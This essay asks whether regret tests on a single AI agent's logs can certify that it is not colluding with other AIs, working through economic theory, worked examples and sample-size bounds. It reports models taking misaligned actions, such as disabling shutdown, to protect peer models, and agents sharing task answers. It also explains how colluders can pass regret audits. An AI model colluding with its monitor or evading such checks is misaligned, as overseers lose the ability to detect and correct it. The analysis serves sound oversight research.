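# Can regret tests on one AI agent's own logs certify that it is not coordinating with other AIs?

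## The question and the ideas it rests on

A regret test uses the record of an agent's past decisions to calculate how much more the agent would have earned had it systematically replaced some of its actions with others. Economists have proposed that regulators treat low regret on a seller's own sales data as evidence that its pricing algorithm is not colluding with competitors' algorithms. A company that runs an AI agent among other AI systems might use the same test to check whether its agent is secretly working with them.

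Such a company would struggle to look for collusion directly. It can read its own agent's records, but it usually cannot read those of the other models the agent meets, which may belong to suppliers, customers or rivals, and it cannot inspect those models' internals. Even access to the internals might not be enough. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) found that published detectors that use internals cannot distinguish agents that collude from agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A test that needs only one agent's records would therefore be very useful, provided that passing it shows the agent is not coordinating with other AIs.

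The proposal comes from the economics of pricing. Simulations had shown that simple learning algorithms, programmed only to maximise their own profit, could settle on high prices and punish each other for cutting them. US courts mostly look for overt communication as proof of collusion, and these algorithms did not communicate overtly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed that a regulator audit the data an algorithm logs while in use, and pass the seller if its regret is low. The paper favoured this over reading source code, which reveals little about a neural network, and over trial runs on simulated inputs, which an algorithm can be designed to cheat, as Volkswagen's cars were designed to cheat emissions tests. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) developed a similar idea in parallel. It built on *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive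 Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022), which had found Japanese auctions with suspiciously few losing bids close to the winning one, a pattern that in its extreme forms competitive bidding could not produce. *Regulating Collusion* proposed enforcing low regret instead of auditing for it: each firm runs its pricing AI inside a "wrapper", a program that follows the AI's recommendations when they raise current profit and overrides them when some systematic replacement would earn more.

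AI safety researchers also want a test for collusion, because many plans for keeping advanced AI in check have one model watch or argue against another, and these plans can fail if the two cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so the watcher may well be a copy of the model it watches. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as open problems how to prevent collusion between AI agents and a monitoring system, and what "independence" between models would have to mean for such plans to work. The worry has some empirical support. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it evaluated took misaligned actions to protect another model, some of them by disabling shutdown processes. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of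 a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used a public wiki to share answers to their tasks.

### Games, logs and payoffs

In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, again and again. In each round every player picks an action, and each player's payoff depends on all the actions together. For two competing sellers, the actions are prices and the payoff is profit. For an agent that reviews another agent's code, the actions might be "approve" and "flag", and someone has to decide what each is worth. Payoff here means the number the auditor uses to score an action in a round, which may not be what the agent is pursuing.

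The log records, for each round, the action one agent took, the probabilities with which it chose among its actions, and the payoff or outcome it observed. The papers on auditing call this a transcript. Other players appear in the log only through their effect on the agent's results. For example, a seller's log shows how much the seller sold at its posted price, and the auditor does not need to know which rival's price cut the sales.

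The test can be applied to one seller alone because Hartline and colleagues require non-collusion to be a unilateral property, one that a seller can achieve whatever the other sellers do. Otherwise an honest firm could fail the test because of its competitors' behaviour.

### External regret and swap regret

Suppose the log covers T rounds, the agent took action aₜ in round t, and uₜ(b) is the payoff that action b would have earned in that round. External regret compares the agent's record with the best single action, held throughout:

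$$\text{external regret}=\max_{b}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(b)-u_t(a_t)\big]$$

Swap regret compares it with the best replacement rule. Such a rule, written σ, assigns to each action a substitute ("whenever you played A, play C instead"), and it may leave some actions as they are:

$$\text{swap regret}=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\big]$$

Economists also call the first quantity best-in-hindsight regret, and the audit papers call the second calibrated regret. If the agent randomises, the auditor can average over the logged probabilities instead of using only the action the agent took, so the result depends less on chance.

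Swap regret is never negative, because the rule that changes nothing is always available and gains nothing. It is also never smaller than external regret, because "replace everything with C" is itself a replacement rule. It can be larger, as the ten-round example below shows. The agent has three actions. It plays A for five rounds and then B for five, and conditions change at the halfway point.

| Rounds | Action the agent played | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
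|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 to 10 | B | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent earns 2 in every round, for a total of 20. Playing A throughout would have earned 10, since A earns nothing in the second half, and playing B throughout would also have earned 10. Playing C throughout would have earned 15, all of it in the first five rounds. External regret is therefore (15 − 20) / 10 = −0.5 a round, which means the agent did better than the best fixed action.

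To compute swap regret, we consider each action separately, using only the rounds in which the agent chose it. In the rounds with A, the agent earned 10. It would have earned nothing by switching to B and 15 by switching to C, a gain of 5. In the rounds with B, it earned 10 and would have earned nothing by switching to either alternative. The best rule is therefore to replace A with C and keep B. The agent would have earned 25 under this rule instead of 20, so its swap regret is (25 − 20) / 10 = +0.5 per round.

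The two measures disagree because the agent could tell the two halves apart, which it revealed by changing its action at round 6. External regret compares the agent with a benchmark that cannot tell them apart, and the agent's advantage over that benchmark hides a steady loss in the first half. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that an agent that varies its actions reveals that it has information, and that low swap regret requires the agent to have made full use of the information it revealed.

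A colluding seller can have swap regret but no external regret. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and face buyers who value each product at somewhere between 0 and 1. If the sellers competed, they would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, Seller 2 posts 0.66 every round. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.3 and everyone else 0.66, matching Seller 2's price when it could have undercut it. With the extra revenue from the low-value buyers, Seller 1 earns more than it would have at any single price, so it has no external regret and would pass an audit that tested only for that. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned more by posting 0.60 whenever it posted 0.66.

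Both formulas hold the other players' actions fixed. The payoff of C in round 3 is what C would have earned against the others' actual actions in that round, ignoring how they might have reacted in round 4. This is an advantage for the proposal. In a repeated game, two sellers may keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut, and this arrangement can be stable without either seller making a mistake. Hartline and colleagues regard such arrangements as collusive. Their test counts the profit forgone by not undercutting as regret, even if the seller has good reason to fear a price war.

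### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. The definition uses a mediator who draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a joint distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the action it receives, given what it can infer from that action about the others' actions. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

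Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and evenly among the three moves, so they tie a third of the time and average −2 a round. Suppose the mediator instead draws evenly from the six combinations that are not ties. A player told to play paper knows that the other holds rock or scissors with equal chance, so paper averages 0. Switching to rock would average −2.5, and switching to scissors would average −3.5. Both players therefore follow their instructions. They never tie, each does better by an average of 2 a round, and neither has any swap regret.

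The arrangement doesn't need a real mediator either. If play starts with rock against scissors and each player then plays the move that beats the other's previous one, the pair cycles through exactly these six combinations forever.

For a single player, Hartline and colleagues call the condition calibrated best response, meaning that each action the agent uses is the best one on average over the rounds in which it uses it. If every player meets the condition, their joint play is a correlated equilibrium. Some learning algorithms drive swap regret towards zero, so if every player uses one, play approaches correlated equilibrium in the long run. A single agent's log can establish at most that this agent meets the condition.

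### Coordination and collusion

The players in the rock-paper-scissors example are coordinating. Coordination here means any dependence between agents' actions that serves a joint end, whether or not they exchange messages. For example, two delivery robots coordinate harmlessly when they avoid each other in a corridor. Collusion is coordination that harms the party the agents are supposed to serve or compete for. A coding agent and a reviewer that let each other's faulty work through are colluding against the company that uses them.

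Decisions are often correlated without any coordination. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because they all know that demand is higher then. Hartline and colleagues use this case to argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices, and they built their test to allow them. Unconnected AI models can also behave alike because they share training data or have similar architectures, which is why *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring.

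The economists' definition of collusion also may not fit all collusion between AI systems. For Hartline and colleagues, colluding sellers keep prices higher than is in each seller's own interest, given what the others charge. A colluder in this sense always gives something up in the current round, and regret measures how much. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that AI systems might also collude because their interests already coincide, in ways their developers did not want. An agent that colludes for this reason may give up nothing.

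### What a certificate might claim

A company that shows a clean regret test could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the agent optimises its own payoff, meaning that no replacement rule would have earned it appreciably more over the logged rounds. Low swap regret means this, if the auditor has the payoffs right. A stronger claim is that the joint outcome is an equilibrium. That also requires the other agents' regret to be low, and the company does not have their logs. The claim the company wants to make is that no coordination took place. Even an equilibrium does not show this, because two players can coordinate so that they never tie and still be in equilibrium.

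The economists get from the modest claim to something like the strongest one by definition. Hartline and colleagues stipulate that a seller who approximately best responds to its competitive environment is not colluding. Chassang and Ortner write that their wrapper "guarantees that AIs cannot collude", though they add that the result is asymptotic and that its value in realistic markets remains to be shown. Hartline, writing later, is more careful. He calls low swap regret "competitive behavior" and grants that people may disagree about what counts as collusion. The stipulation is defensible for pricing, because regulators want to stop sellers from holding back from competition. But a company worried that its agent and the agent's monitor are secretly coordinating can't settle the question by definition. It has to ask how much evidence the modest claim provides against such coordination.

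The test can pass an agent that is colluding (a false pass) or fail one that is innocent (a false alarm). Hartline and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Sellers can collude and still pass by acting as though their costs were higher than they are, because the regulator does not know the true costs. A seller who fails may just be bad at setting prices. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," the computer scientist Aaron Roth told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. "Historically, that hasn't been illegal." The log in the ten-round example looks the same whether the agent left C alone as a favour to a partner or never found out what C was worth.

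The economists respond to concerns about false alarms by pointing out that algorithms with low swap regret are readily available, so a seller who fails the test can adopt one. This is a reasonable answer for price-setting software, but it is less convincing for a company whose agent is a language model, because nobody designed the model to have low swap regret.

More data fixes only some of these errors. Hartline states a guarantee that, given enough rounds, the test will with high probability pass sellers whose regret is below a chosen threshold and fail those whose regret is more than twice that threshold. This guarantee covers only errors in estimating regret, so an agent that colludes without incurring regret will pass however long the log is.

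## What low swap regret rules out

If every agent in a game has low swap regret, their joint play must be close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra established this connection in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell developed it in 2000. The economists' proposal depends on this connection. If two sellers' prices are far from every correlated equilibrium of their market, at least one seller must have substantial swap regret, and an auditor with both logs can find out which.

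### From low regret to equilibrium

Hartline proves the result with the help of an imaginary mediator. Suppose several agents have played T rounds and the mediator has the complete record of what everyone did. It picks one of the T rounds at random, with equal chances, and privately tells each agent which action that agent took in that round. An agent can follow this recommendation or depart from it using some replacement rule σ. If the others follow theirs, agent i's average gain from departing is

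$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\sigma(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\big]$$

where $a_i^t$ is the action agent i took in round t and $a_{-i}^t$ stands for everyone else's actions in that round.

Agent i's swap regret is the largest value of this expression over all σ. So its swap regret is at most e exactly when no way of departing from the recommendations gains it more than e on average. An e-approximate correlated equilibrium is defined by this being true of every agent, so the record is one if and only if every agent's swap regret is at most e.

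The result applies to the record as a whole. Play may never settle down from round to round, as with the rock-paper-scissors players who cycle through six combinations forever. Because e is an average over all rounds, an action that the agent seldom uses can have regret far above e in the rounds where it appears.

### How an agent can keep its swap regret low

This would make a poor standard if an agent needed help from the others to meet it. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 that it does not. Their method turns any learning algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. An agent with k actions runs k separate learners, one for each action. The learner for action A works out what the agent should do in place of A. Each round then goes as follows:

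1. Every learner proposes a set of probabilities for the k actions.
2. The agent looks for probabilities p with a special property: drawing an action directly from p gives the same result as using p to pick a learner and then drawing an action from that learner's proposal.
3. The agent draws its action from p.
4. Each learner receives the payoffs of all the actions, scaled by the probability that p gave to the learner's own action.

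Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The learner for A proposes A with probability 0.8, and the learner for B proposes A with probability 0.4. The agent plays A with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. Such probabilities always exist, since they are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain with k states.

Each learner has external regret of at most r per round, so on its share of the payoffs it earns at most r less per round than any single substitute for its action would have. By the property in step 2, the k learners' payoffs add up to the agent's own payoff. Choosing one substitute for each learner defines a replacement rule, and the substitutes' payoffs add up to what that rule would have earned. The agent's swap regret is therefore at most k times r per round.

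A common choice of learner is exponential weights, which gives each action a probability that grows with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With payoffs between 0 and h, a refined version of the argument bounds swap regret by

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{T}}$$

An agent with ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 can guarantee swap regret below 0.05 after about 37,000 rounds if it learns after each round what every action would have earned. If it sees only the payoff of the action it took, it must sometimes try the others and will need more rounds.

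The guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, even one that a hostile opponent picks, so the standard meets the requirement that a seller be able to satisfy it whatever its competitors do. However, the agent must randomise. An opponent that could predict every move could set the payoff to 0 for the chosen action and 1 for all the others. The agent would then earn nothing, although playing one particular action throughout would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds.

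### One agent's half of the result

The proof deals with the agents one at a time. The inequality for agent i involves only i's payoffs and i's replacement rules, so correlated equilibrium splits into separate conditions, one for each agent. This is the condition that Hartline and colleagues call calibrated best response. For a seller with cost c, it requires of every price p the seller uses that

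$$p\in\arg\max_{p'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(p'-c)\,x(p')\;\big|\;p\big]$$

Here x(p′) is the quantity the seller would sell at price p′, and the average covers the rounds in which it charged p. A seller whose swap regret shrinks to zero meets the condition in the long run.

An agent with low swap regret can still take part in an outcome far from equilibrium if its partner does not have low swap regret.

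Even when everyone passes, play is only known to be near equilibrium, and whether an equilibrium is competitive depends on the game. In the two-seller market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, both sellers could earn more than in competition by charging 0.60 and 0.66. At those prices each seller would gain by undercutting the other, so both have swap regret, but the gains are small. With buyers' values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Seller 1 gives up about 0.006 a round out of a profit of 0.171, and Seller 2 about 0.009 out of 0.120. An auditor who tolerated regret of 0.01 would pass them both.

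In other markets, no threshold on swap regret would rule out high prices. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Both earn 5 if both choose high and 2 if both choose low. If they choose differently, the cheaper seller earns 4, because it cannot serve all the customers it attracts, and the more expensive one earns 1. A seller who undercuts a high price therefore earns 4 instead of 5, so two sellers who always charge the high price have no swap regret, whether they reached that price by explicit agreement or by chance. Low swap regret for every seller guarantees competitive prices only if every correlated equilibrium of the market is competitive.

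Private information widens the range of outcomes that can pass. A seller may know things about demand that neither its rivals nor the auditor know, and the auditor cannot fail it for acting on that knowledge. Hartline shows that the outcomes that can pass are exactly those that would be equilibria under some assumption about who knows what.

### Deals kept by the threat of punishment

In a repeated game, the threat of later punishment can sustain outcomes that are not equilibria of the stage game, and folk theorems describe which ones. Hartline and colleagues rely on a folk theorem that Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved in 1985 for games with a large but finite number of rounds. Under weak conditions, equilibria of the repeated game can come close to any combination of average payoffs that the players could achieve together, provided each player gets at least what it could secure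 against hostile opponents. The threats in these equilibria are credible because carrying them out is in the punisher's interest.

For collusion, this means that equilibria of the repeated game can approximate any stable collusive outcome. A regulator who checked only whether sellers were playing some equilibrium of the repeated game would therefore approve almost any behavior. The regret test applies to the stage game instead.

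The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. The table gives one agent's payoff, and the partner's payoffs mirror it.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's previous move. Neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, each would defect in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Both cooperate in every round, so each log contains only cooperation and a payoff of 3.

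To compute swap regret, the auditor replaces "cooperate" with "defect" and leaves the partner's moves as they were. The agent would have earned 5 instead of 3 in every round, so its swap regret is 2 and it fails, as does its partner. External regret is also 2 here, because the agent used only one action and replacing that action changes every move.

The threat in this arrangement is real, because an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, when its partner retaliates. Cooperating is better if the chance of another round is at least two in three. The threat doesn't appear in either log because neither agent has to carry it out. The auditor doesn't need to find it, though, because a deal that depends on fear of retaliation always requires someone to pass up a gain in the current round.

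In this game the test is strong even with a single log. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the agent's total swap regret. An agent with swap regret of 0.05 per round can have cooperated in at most 5% of the rounds. The same reasoning works in any game where one action is clearly better than the others whatever the other players do.

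A seller can fail the test without having made a deal. Hartline distinguishes two ways that simulated pricing algorithms have reached high prices. Some learn to reward and punish, much like tit-for-tat. Others make statistical mistakes because they treat the market as stable when their rivals are adapting. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two sellers that make such mistakes, again with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. These sellers kept no record of each other's past prices, so they could not retaliate. In most runs they still settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, and Seller 1's regret, computed from its true cost, did not fade over the rounds.

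The test also fails agents whose cooperation harms nobody. For example, two coding agents might work for the same company and share a server. Each could finish its own tasks sooner by taking more than its share, but they take turns, and each would stop doing so if the other did. The company is happy with this arrangement. If the auditor scores each agent by how quickly it finishes its own work, both have high swap regret and fail.

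Defection, the replacement that the test favours, would not have helped them either. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Over 100 rounds it earns 104, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. Switching to defection would therefore have lost the agent almost 2 a round, although the regret calculation counts it as a gain of 2 a round.

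Computer scientists encountered this problem long before anyone proposed regret as a test of collusion. In *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, de Farias and Megiddo (2003) observed that earlier algorithms of this type converge to non-cooperative play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They designed one that accounts for how its actions affect the opponent's later behaviour, and it could induce cooperation.

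### Counting the partner's reaction

Could the auditor use a measure of regret that allows for retaliation? Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed one. They pointed out that ordinary regret compares the agent with a peculiar scenario, in which the opponent reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent secretly plays different ones. Their alternative, policy regret, compares the agent with what it would have earned by playing a different sequence from the start, with the opponent reacting to that sequence:

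$$\text{policy regret}=\max_{b}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(b,\dots,b)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big]$$

The payoff in round t now depends on everything the agent has done so far, because the opponent may respond to any of it. The best constant action for the tit-for-tat players is to cooperate, which they did, so their policy regret is zero even though their swap regret is 2.

Low policy regret is harder to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve it against every opponent. For any algorithm, some opponent punishes the agent's likely opening move for the rest of the game. The agent's ordinary regret is then zero, since nothing it does after the first round changes its payoff, but its policy regret is large. Low policy regret is easier to achieve against an opponent that remembers only the last few rounds. The agent can repeat each action for longer than the opponent's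 memory, measure the action's average payoff once the opponent has adjusted, and learn from those averages.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) showed that policy regret is not simply a stricter standard than ordinary (external) regret, because the two can conflict. In one of its examples, no strategy does well on both measures. The agent can stay loyal or cheat, and its partner in effect rewards loyalty. After two loyal rounds in a row, staying loyal earns 1/2 and cheating earns 1. At any other time the agent earns nothing. Constant loyalty averages 1/2 a round, the most that any strategy can earn over a long game. It also has external regret of 1/2 a round, because cheating would have earned 1 in almost every round if the partner had not reacted. An agent that stays loyal twice, cheats once and repeats the pattern has no external regret, but it averages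 only 1/3.

Ordinary games between self-interested players are less extreme. Arora and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that if both players use algorithms with low external regret that respond only gradually to the other's recent moves, both also have low policy regret. But players with low policy regret can reach outcomes that players with low external regret cannot. These outcomes are called policy equilibria, and in them neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action once the other had reacted to the switch. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate are in a policy equilibrium, because switching to permanent defection would lower either player's payoff from 3 to 1. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

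Hartline and colleagues regard policy equilibria that are not correlated equilibria as collusion, because some seller in them is not best-responding to the prices it faces. They therefore consider algorithms that minimise policy regret a problem for pricing. This is a demanding position, and they quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Requiring low swap regret is roughly such an order, and a firm can comply by running an algorithm like Blum and Mansour's.

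The position makes sense for prices, where one seller's restraint towards another harms customers. It also seems reasonable for an agent that reviews another agent's code, because the company does not want the reviewer to go easy on the author in return for later favours. It makes less sense for the two agents sharing a server. Whether high swap regret is a bad sign depends on whether the agents were supposed to consider each other's interests, which the regret calculation cannot show.

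Policy regret would be difficult to audit in any case. The auditor would have to know how the partner would have responded to actions the agent never took. For the tit-for-tat players, that response is retaliation, which never happened and so appears in neither log. Computing swap regret requires only an estimate of what other actions would have earned against the partner's actual moves.

### Why external regret is not enough

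External regret is easier to keep low than swap regret, and many standard learning algorithms already keep it low. More agents would therefore pass an audit based on external regret without modification, but the audit would support a weaker conclusion. When every agent has low external regret, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the mediator, but a player might gain by deviating after hearing a particular recommendation.

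Hartline illustrates the gap between external and swap regret with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each wins half the time and averages 0. Playing rock every round would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or always playing scissors would have done worse, so neither player has external regret. But each player loses whenever it plays paper, because the other is playing scissors. Replacing paper with rock would turn those losses into wins, a gain of 2 in half the rounds, so each player has an average swap regret of 1 per round.

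The seller that charges low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66 exploits this gap. Its rival charges 0.66 throughout. The assumptions about costs and buyers determine what Seller 1 would earn per round under different pricing policies:

| Seller 1's prices | Profit from low-value buyers | Profit from other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66 (what it did) | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
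| 0.52 for everyone (best single price) | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 and 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

Seller 1 earns only slightly more than it would have with the best single price. Hartline and colleagues expose it by considering a switch from 0.66 to 0.60, which would have raised its profit by 0.013 a round. A switch to 0.52 would have raised it by 0.019.

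This example works only because Seller 1 knows something about its buyers. Hartline and colleagues (2025) show that external regret can fail as a test even when neither seller has such information. In their example, two sellers without costs choose among prices of 1, 2 and 3, and buyers come from the same distribution in every round. The table shows average profits, with Seller 1's first, and omits small terms that vanish as the game gets longer.

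| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 1** | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| **Seller 1 charges 2** | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.70, 0.45 |
| **Seller 1 charges 3** | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

The most profitable correlated equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 2, which earns them 1.23 and 0.77. Seller 2 uses a mean-based algorithm, such as exponential weights. Mean-based algorithms rarely choose a price that would have earned much less in total so far than the best price. Seller 1 exploits this by charging 1 for the first T rounds and 3 for the next 1.1T.

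In the first phase, prices of 1 and 3 would each earn Seller 2 about 0.385 a round, with 1 very slightly ahead, while a price of 2 would earn only 0.30. Seller 2 therefore charges 1. When Seller 1 jumps to 3, a price of 3 earns Seller 2 1.155 a round and a price of 1 earns only 0.795, so Seller 2's algorithm soon moves to 3. Undercutting with a price of 2 would earn more, at 1.23 a round, but its total earnings start the second phase 0.085T behind those of 3 and catch up by only 0.075 a round. It would need about 1.13T rounds to take the lead, and the game ends after 1.1T.

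Over the whole game, the sellers earn an average of 1.259 and 0.788 a round, each about 2.4% more than in the best equilibrium. Buyers pay less than the competitive price in the first phase, more in the second, and about 2.4% more overall. Each seller's external regret is at most an amount that vanishes as the game gets longer. The best single price for either seller was 3, and charging it throughout would have earned them the same as they made. The extra profit is small and the market is artificial, but a test based on external regret would pass both sellers in a game of any length.

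Both sellers do have swap regret. In the rounds when Seller 1 charged 1, it would have earned 0.155 more per round by charging 2, which averages 0.074 per round over the whole game. In the rounds when Seller 2 charged 3, it would have earned 0.075 more per round by charging 2, which averages 0.039 over the whole game. An algorithm with low swap regret would not have stayed at 3 in Seller 2's place, because it tracks regret separately for each action, as Hartline explains of a similar game. Soon after it moved to 3, its record for those rounds would have shown that 2 was doing better, however badly 2 had done before. The two sellers also could not both pass a test of swap regret while earning these profits in the long run, because their joint play would have to approach a correlated equilibrium, and no correlated equilibrium pays them as much.

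## How regret is estimated from one log

The regret calculations so far relied on knowing what every action would have earned in every round. A real log records only what the agent's chosen action earned, so the auditor has to estimate the rest. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues showed how to make this estimate with a standard method from the study of learning algorithms, and how much error to allow for.

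The test uses the actions, probabilities and outcomes in the log. From the quantity a seller sold, the auditor can work out the profit under any cost it considers possible. For other agents the auditor can score the outcome directly. The test then goes as follows:

1. Estimate what each action would have earned in each round.
2. For every pair of actions p and q, estimate the average gain from the replacement "whenever you played p, play q instead".
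3. For each p, keep the largest of these gains, or zero if every replacement loses. Add up the results to get the estimated swap regret.
4. If the agent's costs are uncertain, repeat the calculation for each possible cost and keep the lowest result.
5. Add a margin for error.
6. Pass the agent if the total is at most twice a chosen threshold r.

### Estimating the payoffs of other actions

If an agent takes action B with probability 0.1 in every round, about a tenth of the rounds show what B earns. Because the agent draws its actions at random, those rounds are a fair sample, and the auditor can let each of them stand for ten. In general, if the agent gave action b the probability πₜ(b) in round t, the estimated payoff of b in that round is

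$$\hat u_t(b)=\begin{cases}u_t(b)/\pi_t(b) & \text{if the agent played } b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This method is called inverse-probability weighting or propensity scoring. Its estimate for any single round is far off. If B would earn 0.6 and the agent plays it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 6 when the agent plays B and 0 when it doesn't. But the estimate is right on average, since 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6, and the errors tend to cancel over many rounds. Hartline shows that this works for any payoffs and any positive probabilities, so conditions can change from round to round.

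The following log covers 1,000 rounds. The agent favours A in the first half and B in the second.

| Rounds | Action | Probability | Times played | Average payoff when played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | A | 0.9 | 450 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 500 | B | 0.1 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 501 to 1,000 | A | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 501 to 1,000 | B | 0.9 | 450 | 0.5 |

In the first half, the 50 rounds with B earned 30 in total. Each stands for ten rounds, so the auditor estimates that B would have earned 300 over all 500 rounds, or 0.6 a round. The auditor estimates the other three averages in the same way.

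The estimated gain from replacing p with q weights each round by the probability that the agent would have played p:

$$\hat R_{p\to q}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(p)\big[\hat u_t(q)-\hat u_t(p)\big]$$

Replacing A with B gains 0.2 a round in the first half, when the agent plays A with probability 0.9, and 0.3 a round in the second half, when it plays A with probability 0.1. Weighted by these probabilities and averaged over the whole log, the gain is 0.09 + 0.015 = 0.105. Replacing B with A would lose money in both halves, so the agent should keep B. The agent's estimated swap regret is therefore 0.105.

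An agent with ten actions has ten billion possible replacement rules, but the best rule combines the best substitute for each action. The auditor therefore needs only 90 comparisons, one for each pair of an action and a possible substitute.

Taking the largest gain biases the estimate upward. If two actions are equally good, one of them will usually look better by chance, and the test will count the difference as regret. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, correct for this bias with cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the best substitute and another part to measure its gain. Even without this bias, honest agents can have some regret. In Xu and colleagues' model of an auction, honest bidders whose bids include random noise have regret that grows with the square of the noise, so an auditor who set r close to zero would fail them.

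### The margin for error

If every action always has at least probability π, the margin after T rounds is

$$\delta=kh\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}$$

Here k is the number of actions, h is the highest possible payoff (for a seller, the highest price) and α is the error rate the auditor will accept. The margin shrinks as the log grows and is larger for agents that rarely try some of their actions.

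For the log above, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error rate of 0.05, the margin is about 2.2. Regret can't exceed 1 in this setting, so every agent with a log this short would fail. Hartline and colleagues add the margin so that an agent can't pass simply because its log contains too little evidence.

With enough rounds, an agent passes the test with probability at least 1 − α if its true regret is at most r, and fails with at least that probability if its regret is at least 2r under every cost the auditor considers possible. An agent whose regret is between r and 2r may pass or fail.

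### How many rounds are enough

The number of rounds that Hartline and colleagues give as sufficient is

$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{kh}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2$$

Suppose a seller has ten possible prices, the highest of which is 1, and let r = 0.05, α = 0.05 and π = 0.001. The logarithm is about 8.3, the second factor is 200² = 40,000 and the third is 1,001², or about a million. The result is about 6.6 × 10¹¹ rounds, which would take about 1,800 years at a million decisions a day.

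Even this figure is too low for the guarantee as stated. After that many rounds the margin δ is r, but the proof in the paper's appendix requires it to be at most r/2. An honest agent with regret r might have an estimated regret of r + δ. Adding the margin brings the total to r + 2δ, which is within the limit of 2r only if δ is at most r/2. Halving the margin takes four times as many rounds, about 2.7 × 10¹² in this example.

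These numbers are theoretical upper bounds. Nobody has measured how many rounds the test needs in practice, and it probably needs far fewer. The proof allows for the largest possible error in every round's estimate, about 1,000 in this example. Errors that large occur only when the agent plays one of its rare actions, which may happen once in a thousand rounds. A bound based on the variance of the estimates would grow with 1/π instead of its square, and would lower 6.6 × 10¹¹ to about 700 million.

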